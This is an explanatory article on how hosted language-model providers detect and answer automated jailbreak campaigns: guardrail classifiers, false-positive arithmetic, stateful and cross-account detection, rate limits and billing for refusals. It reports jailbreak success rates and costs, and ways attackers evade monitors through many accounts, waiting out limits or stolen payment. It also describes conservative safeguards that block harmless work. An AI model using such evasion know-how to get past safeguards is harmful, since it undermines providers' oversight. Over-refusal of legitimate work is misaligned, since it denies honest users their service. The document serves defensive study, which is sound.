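# How deployed language models should respond to automated jailbreak campaigns

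## What is an automated jailbreak campaign, and what can a provider do about one?

Companies known as providers run large language models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 on servers they control, and customers use the models through an app or a programming interface. Providers add safeguards against uses such as weapons development, fraud and hacking. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what the safeguards are meant to prevent. In an automated jailbreak campaign, software generates and sends many attempted jailbreaks, often through several accounts, and uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next ones.

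Providers have more options when they host a model than when they release its weights, because every request passes through their machines. Someone who downloads the weights can tamper with the model out of the developer's sight. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, note that providers of hosted models can add layers of defence beyond the model's own training, and usually do. These providers can also delay a request, refuse it or block the sender. But honest customers use the same service, and some of them look like attackers.

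### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a chemistry teacher asks a model why bleach and ammonia give off a dangerous gas. The question is harmless, but it is close enough to the topic of chemical weapons that it might trigger a safeguard.

The provider's servers first confirm that the account is in good standing and look up what it is allowed to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes identity verification, tiers of access and monitoring for suspicious patterns of calls. An account's history can also affect how the model responds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful applications) from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

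The input check is next, and it is the first guardrail. A guardrail is a system outside the main model that checks requests, outputs or proposed actions and can block them. The usual kind is a safety classifier, which scores content for a type of harm and blocks it above a set threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to build one. A general language model given a short instruction to judge the text is quick to set up, but it adds cost and delay to every request. A model trained for the purpose costs less to run but takes longer to build. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the main model's internal computations, adds almost no delay, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

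If the teacher's question passes, the main model, which has its own safety training, either answers or refuses. An output check then scores the answer. It can run while the model is still writing and cut the answer off. The provider may also keep a log, which can be analyzed later for patterns that the real-time checks missed. Human reviewers may be better at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and customers may not want strangers reading their conversations.

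*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the middle of this sequence as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt, the inner filter checks the input and the outer filter checks the output. It counts an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the input check, the answer passes the output check, and the answer is harmful. An attack's success rate against the model alone can therefore overstate its success rate against the deployed service. OpenAI measures Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the production classifiers, so its figures describe only the model layer.

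### What the provider can observe

A curious person who tries to jailbreak a model types a handful of prompts and gives up after a few refusals. An automated campaign produces a different pattern in the logs. Researchers who test safeguards produce much the same pattern as a campaign, so their work is a fair guide to what campaign traffic looks like.

The first sign of an automated campaign is a high volume of repetitive traffic. Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, tried each of 1,500 candidate jailbreaks with the same 40 harmful requests, which makes 60,000 combinations for each model in the first round. A provider looking at this traffic would see the same jailbreaks and the same requests recur in different combinations.

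Attackers then use partial successes to choose what to try next. In the FAR.AI test, a candidate that worked on at least half of the requests in one subject area went on to 24 new requests in that area, and those that passed that round went on to the full set of 72. In the logs, this would appear as failures across many wordings, followed by traffic concentrated on the few that had worked.

Most attempts in an automated jailbreak campaign fail, so the share of refusals is high. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Under the strongest attack, about 44% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 9% of those on Opus 4.8 got no reply. Many of the replies to the other attempts were harmless. A customer who got these results would complain or leave,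 but an automated program keeps sending attempts.

All of these signs weaken when the attacker spreads the work over many accounts. The best evidence comes from a neighbouring problem, distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) cites an Anthropic report of distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and studies what a provider can learn from the requests alone when payment and network data no longer link the accounts. On real chat traffic, monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts acting together caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

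That result comes from tests in which the 50 hostile accounts made up 14 to 50% of the monitored accounts, a far larger share than a large provider could expect. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught much while keeping false alarms low. Even at the higher shares, one version of the monitor caught only 12 to 31% of the hostile accounts, though almost all the accounts in the groups it flagged were hostile.

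Ordinary users also coordinate, as when students work on the same problems before a deadline or a company's scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. When Khilar simulated honest customers running a standard mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts, the monitor fired in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. A false positive is an honest request or account that the provider treats as an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it treats as honest use. Jailbreak campaigns may be somewhat easier to find than distillation because they also produce refusals and classifier blocks that the provider can count, although safety researchers produce those too.

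### How well current safeguards hold up

How easily an automated search finds jailbreaks depends heavily on the provider and on the kind of attack. Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). In tests in June and July 2026, a random search through 1,000 candidates found 63 against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, and 18 against Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. Another 500 candidates, chosen by an experienced tester, yielded 385 against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Neither search found any against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that a universal jailbreak for either of those two would cost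 at least $14,000.

These were static attacks, fixed in advance. The test left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's answers, because they cost too much to run at that scale. Timm and colleagues say adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Franco ran both kinds. The strongest adaptive attack drew a harmful answer for 5.0% of harmful aims against Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against the newer Fable 5.1, while static obfuscation succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models it was tested on. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, but the attacking model also changed between the two rounds, which may account for some of the difference.

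So Fable 5 looks very strong in one study and imperfect in the other, and both results can be right. Franco counted any single harmful answer, across ten categories from insults to malware. FAR.AI required one jailbreak to work on most requests in an area of extreme danger, and it focused on the areas developers have worked hardest to safeguard.

Filters add protection, but how much depends heavily on the filter. Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique they tried. One technique aimed at Llama 2 passed OpenAI's moderation filter 81% of the time, but passed OpenAI's o3 model, acting as a filter, 2% of the time. The filters also blocked some harmless requests, and the study's target models are now old. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reports that attackers with ten tries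 succeeded about half the time. That figure comes from developers' own reports and covers models released up to July 2025, which are also old by now. It concerns prompt injection, a related kind of attack in which malicious instructions redirect a model.

A program can make far more than ten attempts. If each attempt independently succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 86% when p is 0.2% and n is 1,000. OpenAI accordingly reports one of its robustness measures by the number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. Real attempts are not independent, however. Franco found that adaptive attacks, when they worked, usually did so within one or two refinements, and that further rounds added little. If that holds generally, a campaign gains more by moving on to other harmful requests than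 by persisting with one, and a provider that waits for a long run of refusals on a single request will often act too late.

### The possible responses

The Frontier Model Forum describes interventions that grow with the threat: providers block or modify an answer, end the session, flag the content for human review and, in severe cases, go to the police. Against a suspected campaign the choices are wider. In rough order of severity, a provider can:

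- log the traffic and go on answering while staff or software examine it;
- slow the account by lowering its rate limit, the cap on the requests or tokens (small pieces of text) that it may use in a given time;
- charge more for suspicious use, so that a search through thousands of prompts becomes expensive;
- tighten the safeguards by widening the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the provider blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through;
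- fall back to a less capable model, which answers a blocked request in place of the one the customer asked for;
- suspend the account, for a time or for good;
- withdraw the model from everyone.

The order is only rough because the responses differ in whom they affect. A suspension affects one account, and if the provider suspends the wrong one, all the harm falls on one customer. Tighter safeguards can apply to a few flagged users, as with Astra's stricter refusals, or to every customer of the model, most of whom are not involved in the attack.

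### Why "fail-safe" has two meanings here

A provider in doubt might want to choose the fail-safe option. Engineers call a device fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a harmless state. In a train's air brake, for example, a loss of pressure in the brake pipe applies the brakes, so a burst hose stops the train. The passengers arrive late, but a stationary train is usually safe.

An electric door lock is a harder case, because it should unlock if the power fails during a fire but stay locked if a burglar has cut the power. The designer can't say which state is safe without first deciding what the lock should protect against.

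A guardrail sometimes gives no verdict because it has crashed or has more requests than it can handle. A system that then lets requests through is fail-open, and one that blocks them is fail-closed. Neither default prevents both misuse and loss of service. A fail-closed system prevents misuse, but it also blocks legitimate users, such as a chemistry teacher, a hospital, or a software company whose tools depend on the model. This is a denial of service, which means the system is unavailable to people entitled to use it. Attackers traditionally cause one by flooding a server until it stops responding, but making a system refuse its honest users has the same effect. A fail-open system keeps running, but anyone who can stall the guardrail can get past it.

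The same conflict arises when the guardrail works but the provider is unsure whether an account is part of an attack. Suspending the account stops any attack it was part of, but denies service to its owner if the suspicion was wrong.

Timm and colleagues compare good safeguards to an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails. This comparison fits the problem better than the train does, because an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers rely on a second engine. A second, independent guardrail would similarly reduce how often a provider has to fall back on a default, but the provider would still have to choose which default to use when the same flood of requests overwhelms both guardrails.

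## How sure must a provider be before it acts?

How often a provider suspends the wrong customer depends partly on its detector's accuracy, but mostly on how rare attacks are. When nearly all traffic is legitimate, even a very accurate detector produces mainly false alarms. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem; here, the base rate is the share of requests that are attacks.

### Why most flags are wrong

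In an invented example, a provider receives 10 million requests in a day, and 1,000 of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests. It therefore flags 950 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests, so under 9% of its flags are correct. If the provider blocked every flagged request, it would block about ten legitimate requests for each attack it stopped.

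Catching every attack would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more, but it would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 before half of the flags were right. The usual way to lower it is to raise the detector's threshold, which lets more attacks through. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Cisco built to protect language models, and notes that attacks are rare and that operators need very low false-positive rates. Cisco tests each new detection rule on stored prompts before release to check that it does not block legitimate use.

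The base rate also changes from day to day. Suppose a campaign sends 60,000 requests, as many as FAR.AI's first round of tests against a single model. If they were part of the same 10 million, the detector would raise 57,000 true alarms and still only about 10,000 false ones, so 85% of its flags would be right. The provider would also see daily flags jump from about 11,000 to 67,000. It could be fairly confident that a campaign was under way long before it knew which accounts were responsible. But harmless requests can surge too. A news story about a poisoning could lead thousands of people to ask the model about the poison.

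### Counting flags per account

A provider can do much better by waiting for several flags from the same account. Take a rule that acts after three flags in 20 requests. If the detector flags each request independently with probability q, the chance that an account trips the rule is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^20 − 20q(1 − q)^19 − 190q²(1 − q)^18

where the three subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. An honest account with a q of 0.1% trips the rule about once in a million times. An attacker trips it 99.98% of the time, even if the detector flags only half of the attacker's requests.

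Suppose the 10 million requests in the invented example come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each, and 50 of the accounts belong to attackers. The rule would almost certainly catch all 50, and it would probably catch no more than one honest account. Busy customers fare somewhat worse, because the rule tests them again with every request. A company that sent a million honest requests a day through one account would trigger the rule about once every six days.

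These results assume that the detector's false positives are independent and equally rare for every honest user. Suppose instead that it flags 20% of the ordinary requests from a biologist who studies pathogens. The same formula gives her about a 79% chance of tripping the rule. Her false positives share a cause, her subject, so once the provider has seen one, the next two add little information. An attacker is only about 1.26 times as likely as she is to trip the rule, so the rule is nearly useless for telling them apart.

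Even a small share of such customers makes the rule unreliable. Suppose 2,500 of the 500,000 accounts belong to people like her, and these accounts produce all 10,000 of the day's false alarms. The detector's average false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but the rule now catches about 1,985 honest accounts along with the 50 attackers. Only 2.5% of the accounts it catches are hostile, which is worse than the single flags did. Neither the average nor a test collection with few biologists' prompts would reveal the problem. The provider would have to measure false positives separately for customers whose work lies close to the forbidden subjects.

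Using more of an account's history can make the problem worse. The Frontier Model Forum lists detectors that adjust their sensitivity to context and user history as a promising direction for research. But if the history consists of past flags, the biologist's record makes the detector more sensitive to her, which adds more flags to her record. The provider would be counting one mistake many times. A history that included her verified profession, or an earlier review that cleared her, would make the detector less sensitive to her.

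### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that an account is attacking, given all the evidence. Acting against an honest user has a cost C, and acting against an attacker has a benefit B. The average gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)C

which is positive when

p > C / (C + B).

If a response does as much harm to an honest user as it does good against an attacker, the provider should be more than 50% sure that the user is an attacker before using it. If the harm is a twentieth of the good, the provider needs to be only about 5% sure.

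C includes the user's lost work as well as the provider's lost revenue and reputation. B includes only the harm that the response prevents, which is easy to overestimate. Suspending an attacker who can open another account in five minutes prevents very little harm, however dangerous the attacker's aims are.

The table applies the formula to three responses, again with invented values for C and B.

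| Response | C | B | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the account | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Answer with a weaker model | 5 | 40 | 11.1% |
| Suspend the account | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A single flag in the earlier example, with its 8.7% chance of being right, would justify only slowing the account. A mild response does little harm to an honest user flagged by mistake, but it usually has a smaller benefit too, so it needs less evidence only if the harm falls by more than the benefit does. If an attacker's program can wait out a delay, B is close to zero and no amount of evidence would make the delay worthwhile.

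The table understates how sure a provider should be before it suspends anyone, because it compares each response with doing nothing rather than with the next milder response. Compared with switching the account to the weaker model, suspension adds 60 to the benefit and 95 to the cost, so it is better only if the provider is more than 95/(95 + 60), or about 61%, sure. By the same reasoning, the weaker model is better than slowing the account only above about 17%.

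Very high stakes lower the threshold again. If suspending an attacker who sought help with a biological weapon were worth 10,000 on the same scale, the threshold would drop to about 1%, and one flag would be enough. The provider would then suspend roughly ten honest users for every attacker. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to argue that C is too low or that B is too high. Both are plausible, because the honest users would include many of the biologists who work on vaccines, and a determined attacker might well come back under another name.

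The provider can also gather more evidence before it decides. The Frontier Model Forum cites Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where authorised employees assess flagged content when the confidence of the automated classification is too low. A person who read the biologist's requests might clear her in minutes. At five minutes each, though, the 11,000 daily flags in the invented example would occupy about 114 people working eight-hour shifts. Review therefore works best after a less labour-intensive method has reduced the number of cases. It should also come before a suspension, because even a good appeals process leaves the customer without the service while it runs.

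### Comparing a request with earlier ones

One of the clearest signs of a campaign is that its requests resemble one another, but detectors that assess each request separately miss this. Researchers first used this sign against attacks on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In these attacks, the attacker alters a picture slightly, sends it, reads the label and repeats until the classifier makes the mistake the attacker wants. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping each user's recent pictures and comparing every new one with them.

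Chen and colleagues' method uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar lists. For each new picture, the system finds the 50 most similar ones in the user's history and calculates the average distance to them. If the average is below a threshold, the system reports an attack and the provider can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would be reported as attacks, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate.

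They measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would lose. Both of the standard attacks they tested eventually succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. If each detection closed an account, the attacker would have to buy hundreds or thousands of accounts to get one picture past the classifier. This is a useful way to estimate B, because a suspension costs the attacker at least the price of a replacement account. But *Blacklight* (2020), which proposed a competing defence, pointed out that comparing so many pictures required a lot of computation, and that the detector cleared its history after each detection. The detector therefore caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed.

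Chen and colleagues' false-positive rate of 0.1% also rested on an assumption much like the one that failed for the biologist, namely that honest users send the pictures in a standard collection in random order. Real users may send many pictures of the same thing, such as successive frames from one camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a second check, on the classifier's outputs over time, meant to distinguish these users from attackers. The check is based on the assumption that the outputs for an attacker's pictures depend on one another in a way that the outputs for honest frames do not.

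People who use language models repeat themselves even more. They reword a question when the answer disappoints them, or ask for the same paragraph five times in different tones. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends a narrower check for near-duplicates of requests that the system has already refused, and calls high similarity among them a strong indicator of repeated jailbreak attempts. This is probably a better sign than similarity alone, but the biologist will produce it too, because a researcher whose reasonable question is refused will naturally rephrase it.

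Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) address honest rewording directly in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Their system, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, which is a different goal from a jailbreak but often involves similar traffic. It links each new request in a session to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. When the requests in a linked group are unusually similar, a second model examines the pattern of links and judges whether it looks like an attack or ordinary revision. Nayan and colleagues added this step because similarity scores alone flag too many honest conversations.

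In a test against ordinary multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.34 to 3.42% of honest traffic. That is a strong test result, but if 1 in 10,000 conversations were an attack, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. A flag could therefore justify a mild response or a review, but not a suspension by itself.

Other detectors look at everything a user has sent, across separate conversations. This matters when each request seems harmless but the combination is dangerous. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and asked a language model to judge them together. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hostile case higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3-70B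 as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both models are old, and a stronger judge might do better.

Keeping the most suspicious prompts stops a long, innocent history from hiding an attack, but it also misrepresents a busy specialist. If the biologist sent 400 requests and the detector flagged 20% of them, the judge might see only prompts from those 80.

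*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) avoids some of this distortion by counting each kind of evidence only once. Experts list the components that each type of attack requires. A language model then checks which of them the main model has produced in each of a user's sessions, and the system flags the user when the combined list covers enough of one type of attack. A hundred sessions that yield the same component count no more than one, so the biologist could ask about a single pathogen every day without raising her total. But the system never removes a component from the list, so it might eventually flag a customer who has legitimately worked on many related subjects for years.

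In tests on 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. The simpler detector had better precision, with 96.2% of its flags correct. Isak and Dressman describe the test set as balanced. If that means half of the scenarios were attacks, the simpler detector wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the others. At that rate, in traffic with one attack in 10,000, only about one in 400 of its flags would be correct. However, some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which are harder to judge than ordinary conversations, so its false-positive rate in practice could be lower.

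Giving a detector more history does not always help. On the 26 attacks spread over several sessions in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a judge that read one session at a time caught 14, and a judge that read the full log caught 13. Six of the attacks were visible in a single session but not in the full log, where a lot of irrelevant text surrounded the evidence. The two judges missed different attacks, and adding a third judge that read a selection of the log brought the combined total to 21. This supports running several detectors, although each one adds its own false positives.

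Attackers adapt to detection across requests, and both Chen and colleagues and Brown and colleagues found that it works less well when they do.

### Linking accounts

All of these methods depend on linking requests that come from the same person. When an attacker uses many accounts, the provider has to infer which ones belong together. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) argues that account-level evidence can work only if the same identities take part repeatedly and the investigator can link them. One-off attacks and disposable accounts may leave no evidence that distinguishes attackers from innocent users. The paper tested its method partly on Amazon data rather than on language-model traffic.

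A provider may still be able to identify the attacker from behaviour alone. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify sessions from the same campaign without knowing who had sent them. They studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, in AI agents (models that can use tools such as search or a file system). Their system compares the order in which the agent uses its tools, including what it does after an error, and small writing habits such as punctuation and phrasing. It also records timing, but this did not help on their data. The system distinguished pairs of sessions in the same campaign from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.82, while detectors designed to judge single sessions did little better than chance.

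An AUC of 0.82 is well below what a provider would need to close accounts, and the base-rate problem is worse for pairs than for requests. A thousand sessions make 499,500 pairs. If 20 of those sessions belong to one campaign, only 190 of the pairs, or about 1 in 2,600, consist of two sessions from that campaign. The benchmark was also artificial, with campaigns making up 15% of it. Khilar's monitors for distillation had the same difficulty with whole groups of accounts.

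Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details, device fingerprints (technical features that identify a machine), login tokens and internet addresses, which are harder to vary between accounts than user names. They leave testing these links to future work. Such links are probably better evidence than the text of the prompts, especially when dozens of new accounts share a payment card. But a university laboratory might also use one card and one internet address for all its researchers. A provider that linked accounts this way would count the biologist's flags against her colleagues, who work on the same pathogens and have probably collected flags of their own.

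## Do rate limits and charges stop automated attackers?

Rate limits and charges do little harm to a customer flagged by mistake, so a provider can use them on weak evidence or apply them to everyone. They rarely stop a campaign on their own, because an attacker can wait, pay or open more accounts. But they do raise the cost of each success, and by much more when the provider also closes attackers' accounts quickly.

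### How a rate limit works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Each account has a bucket of permits, called "tokens", which are unrelated to the pieces of text that a model reads. Each request uses one permit, and the server adds permits at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the server rejects requests until the next permit arrives. If the bucket holds b permits and gains r per second, an account can send at most b + rt requests in t seconds. With room for 10 permits and one new permit per second, an account sending as fast as possible can make 70 requests in the first minute and 60 in each minute after that.

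A simpler system would count requests and reset the count at the start of every minute. An account with a limit of 60 could then send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and another 60 a second later. A bucket prevents this by refilling gradually. Anthropic uses one, and warns customers in *Rate limits* that it may enforce 60 requests per minute as one request per second.

Anthropic separately limits requests, input tokens and output tokens (here, tokens are pieces of text), and it caps each customer's monthly spending. On the lowest standard tier, a customer of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can send 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens and receive 100,000 output tokens per minute. These limits are far too high to stop a campaign. If each of the 60,000 requests in FAR.AI's first round were 1,000 tokens long and the model refused them all without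 writing anything, one account could send the whole round in two hours. If the model wrote 500 tokens in response to each request, the round would take five hours.

Providers also differ in whether their input limits count cached text, which their servers have stored from an earlier request. Anthropic's generally don't, while those of xAI, the company behind Grok, do. Campaign traffic is repetitive, so it would probably reach a limit like xAI's sooner, but so would a law firm that asks a hundred questions about the same long contract.

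New accounts can have tighter limits than established ones. Anthropic says that, to help prevent fraud and abuse, it may start new customers below its standard limits and raise them as the customer builds up a history. It also rejects some requests when a customer's usage rises sharply. Both rules make a new account less useful to an attacker, but they also slow down a start-up on the day it launches a product. Anthropic applies its limits to the whole organisation, so attackers cannot raise their limit by creating more access keys and have to register as a new customer instead.

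A provider could also limit refusals, since campaigns produce many of them. Suppose each account is allowed 24 refusals a day. The biologist from the previous section, whose requests are flagged 20% of the time, could send about 120 requests a day before reaching the limit. In Franco's tests, 44% of the strongest attack's attempts on Claude Fable 5 got no reply. If each of those counted as a refusal, the attacker would get about 55 tries a day. But only 9% of attempts on Opus 4.8 got no reply, which would allow about 267 tries a day, more than twice the biologist's allowance. A limit on refusals therefore works best against unskilled attackers, and it can restrict an honest specialist more than a skilled attacker.

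### Why many small tries add up

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, an attacker with 100 tries succeeds about 10% of the time, and an attacker with 10,000 tries succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. A limit of 100 tries per account holds an attacker with one account to that 10% chance, but an attacker with 100 accounts still gets 10,000 tries. If the limit resets daily, an attacker with one account has about a 50% chance of success within a week.

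When p is small, the attacker's overall chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of n and p, so making each try ten times less likely to work is as effective as allowing a tenth as many tries. But an attacker can get more tries by buying accounts, whereas raising p requires finding a better attack. To hold an attacker with 10,000 tries to a 10% overall chance of success, the safeguards would have to reduce p to about 1 in 95,000.

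Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Sending the same text again adds very little to the chance of success. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, warns that resubmitting a refused request to the same model triggers the block again.

The formula also applies only if every harmful request is equally hard to get through. Suppose 10% of them have a p of 0.01 and the rest never succeed. The average p is still 0.001, but 10,000 tries at a single request would succeed only 10% of the time, and 100 tries would succeed 6.3% of the time. A limit of 100 tries would then prevent less than half of the possible successes. This pattern is closer to Franco's finding that successful adaptive attacks usually worked early.

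In other cases, the attacker's chances improve with practice, because each refusal or partial answer can guide the next try. A campaign can also share what it learns between accounts, so closing one account does not remove that knowledge. The chances rise most when the attacker finds a universal jailbreak. With one that just met FAR.AI's 75% standard, an attacker limited to 100 requests would get about 75 harmful answers. A low limit is therefore much more useful while the attacker is still searching than afterward, and a provider that waits for proof of an attack before lowering the limit may act too late.

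### What a success costs the attacker

With independent tries, an attacker needs 1/p of them on average for one success. If each try costs c, the tries cost c/p. If the provider closes each account after L tries, the attacker also needs about 1/(pL) accounts, each at a price of a. The expected cost of a success is therefore

c/p + a/(pL).

The value of c depends on token prices and on whether the provider charges for refusals. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). At these prices, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents. If the model refuses before it writes anything, the request costs 0.8 cents when Anthropic bills for it and nothing when it doesn't.

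If 90% of an attacker's tries end in such a refusal, the average try costs 0.28 cents when refusals are free and 1 cent when they are billed. The table uses these costs, p = 0.001, and an invented price of $5 per account.

| Tries before the account closes (L) | Accounts per success | Cost per success, refusals free | Cost per success, refusals billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | $7.80 | $15.00 |
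| 100 | 10 | $52.80 | $60.00 |
| 10 | 100 | $502.80 | $510.00 |

Billing adds $7.20 in every row. That nearly doubles the attacker's cost when accounts last for 1,000 tries, but it makes almost no difference when they last for 10. Closing accounts sooner has a far larger effect. (The first row is slightly too low, because nobody can buy part of an account. The true average there is about 1.6 accounts.)

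A rate limit can have a large effect through L. Suppose a reviewer takes eight hours to confirm that an account is hostile and close it. With a limit of 100 requests a day, the account would have sent about 33 by then, and the attacker would spend about $150 on accounts for each success. With a limit of 4,000 requests a minute, it could in principle have sent 1.9 million, and the cost of the account would hardly matter. So a delay that an attacker could easily wait out is worthwhile if the provider uses the time to investigate.

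Better safeguards raise the attacker's cost even more reliably, because p divides both parts of it. Halving p doubles the cost in every row. FAR.AI's estimates suggest that p also differs widely between models in practice. A universal jailbreak would cost at least 240 times as much for Claude Fable 5 as for Grok 4.5. Token prices alone are unlikely to explain that gap. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, 20 times the $2.50 that xAI lists for a version of Grok 4.20, though the price of Grok 4.5 may be different.

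Some attackers will pay less than these figures suggest. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount on requests sent in batches, and new customers get a small amount of free credit. An attacker who uses stolen cards or someone else's account pays nothing for the tokens, because the victim gets the bill.

### Anthropic's charge for refusals

Anthropic provides the main real example of charging for refusals, and it changed its policy twice in 2026. On 2 June it stopped charging for API requests that its models refused before producing any output, according to *Claude Platform* (2026), an earlier edition of its release notes. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that Bricken and colleagues called "deliberately conservative". They acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block harmless technical work, so it made sense not to charge for those mistakes.

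On 24 September, Anthropic announced that it was "resuming billing" for these early refusals in three categories: biology, work that could help to develop competing AI models (which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict), and reasoning extraction. Reasoning extraction means trying to make a model write out its internal reasoning, which people can use for distillation. The change applied on every platform that sells access to the models. The table compares Anthropic's June and November documentation.

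| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before any output, in the three categories | Free | Billed like any other request |
| Refusal before any output, cyber | Free | Free |
| Refusal partway through an answer | Billed for the input and the output so far | Billed for the input and the output so far |
| Refusal before any output counts against rate limits | No | Yes |

The rate-limit change in the last row may matter as much as the billing change. Under the June edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, an early refusal was free and didn't count against the customer's rate limit. An attacker could therefore fail as often as the servers allowed, and only attempts that got past the classifiers counted against the limit. By November, every refusal counted, including those in the free categories. The September announcement covered only billing, so the rate-limit change may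 have come on a different date.

According to the November edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the company's safeguards. Anthropic chose the categories where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026, and it may change the list as it continues to measure. Cyber refusals stay free, as do refusals for other harms or with no stated category. The same rule applies in Anthropic's own apps.

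Billed refusals also count toward the customer's monthly spending cap. If FAR.AI's 60,000 first-round requests all met early refusals in a billed category, they would cost about $480 at Fable 5.2's prices, just under the $500 monthly cap on the lowest standard tier. One customer on that tier could run the first round but do very little more until the next month. If the refusals were free, the customer would never approach the cap. An attacker could get around this limit too by using several accounts, but would have to supply payment details for each one, which might help the provider link them.

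### Who is deterred, and who pays for mistakes

A curious person who tries 20 short jailbreaks would pay about 16 cents for the refusals and probably wouldn't notice. A $480 charge for tens of thousands of attempts might well deter a student, but it might also deter a safety researcher without a budget, whose findings could have helped the provider.

Organised attackers are harder to deter. They weigh the cost of a success against its value. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may value one good answer at far more than $7.20, or even $7,200. A distiller needs very many answers, each worth little, so a small charge per attempt is more likely to make the work unprofitable. If half of a distiller's attempts were refused early, collecting a million answers of the size used above would cost $28,000 for the answers and another $8,000 for the refusals. That is a noticeable increase,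 though a company trying to copy a leading model could probably afford it. The charge therefore seems better suited to deterring reasoning extraction than biological misuse, even though a single success could do the most harm in biology.

Honest customers are charged when a classifier wrongly flags their requests, and together they can pay more than the attackers when attacks are few. In the previous section's invented example, a detector flagged 950 attacks and about 10,000 honest requests in a day. If the provider refused them all and charged 0.8 cents each, the attackers would pay $7.60 and the honest customers about $80. On the day of the large campaign, when the detector flagged 57,000 attacks, the attackers would pay $456 and the honest customers still about $80.

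Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by billing only where false positives are few, but its descriptions don't make clear how large the problem is. The release notes refer to low *volumes* of false positives, while the help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* refers to the lowest *rates*. Whether the charge is fair depends on the share of billed refusals that are mistakes, which neither measure gives. A category could have few mistakes in total because few honest people ask about the subject, and those mistakes could still make up most of its refusals.

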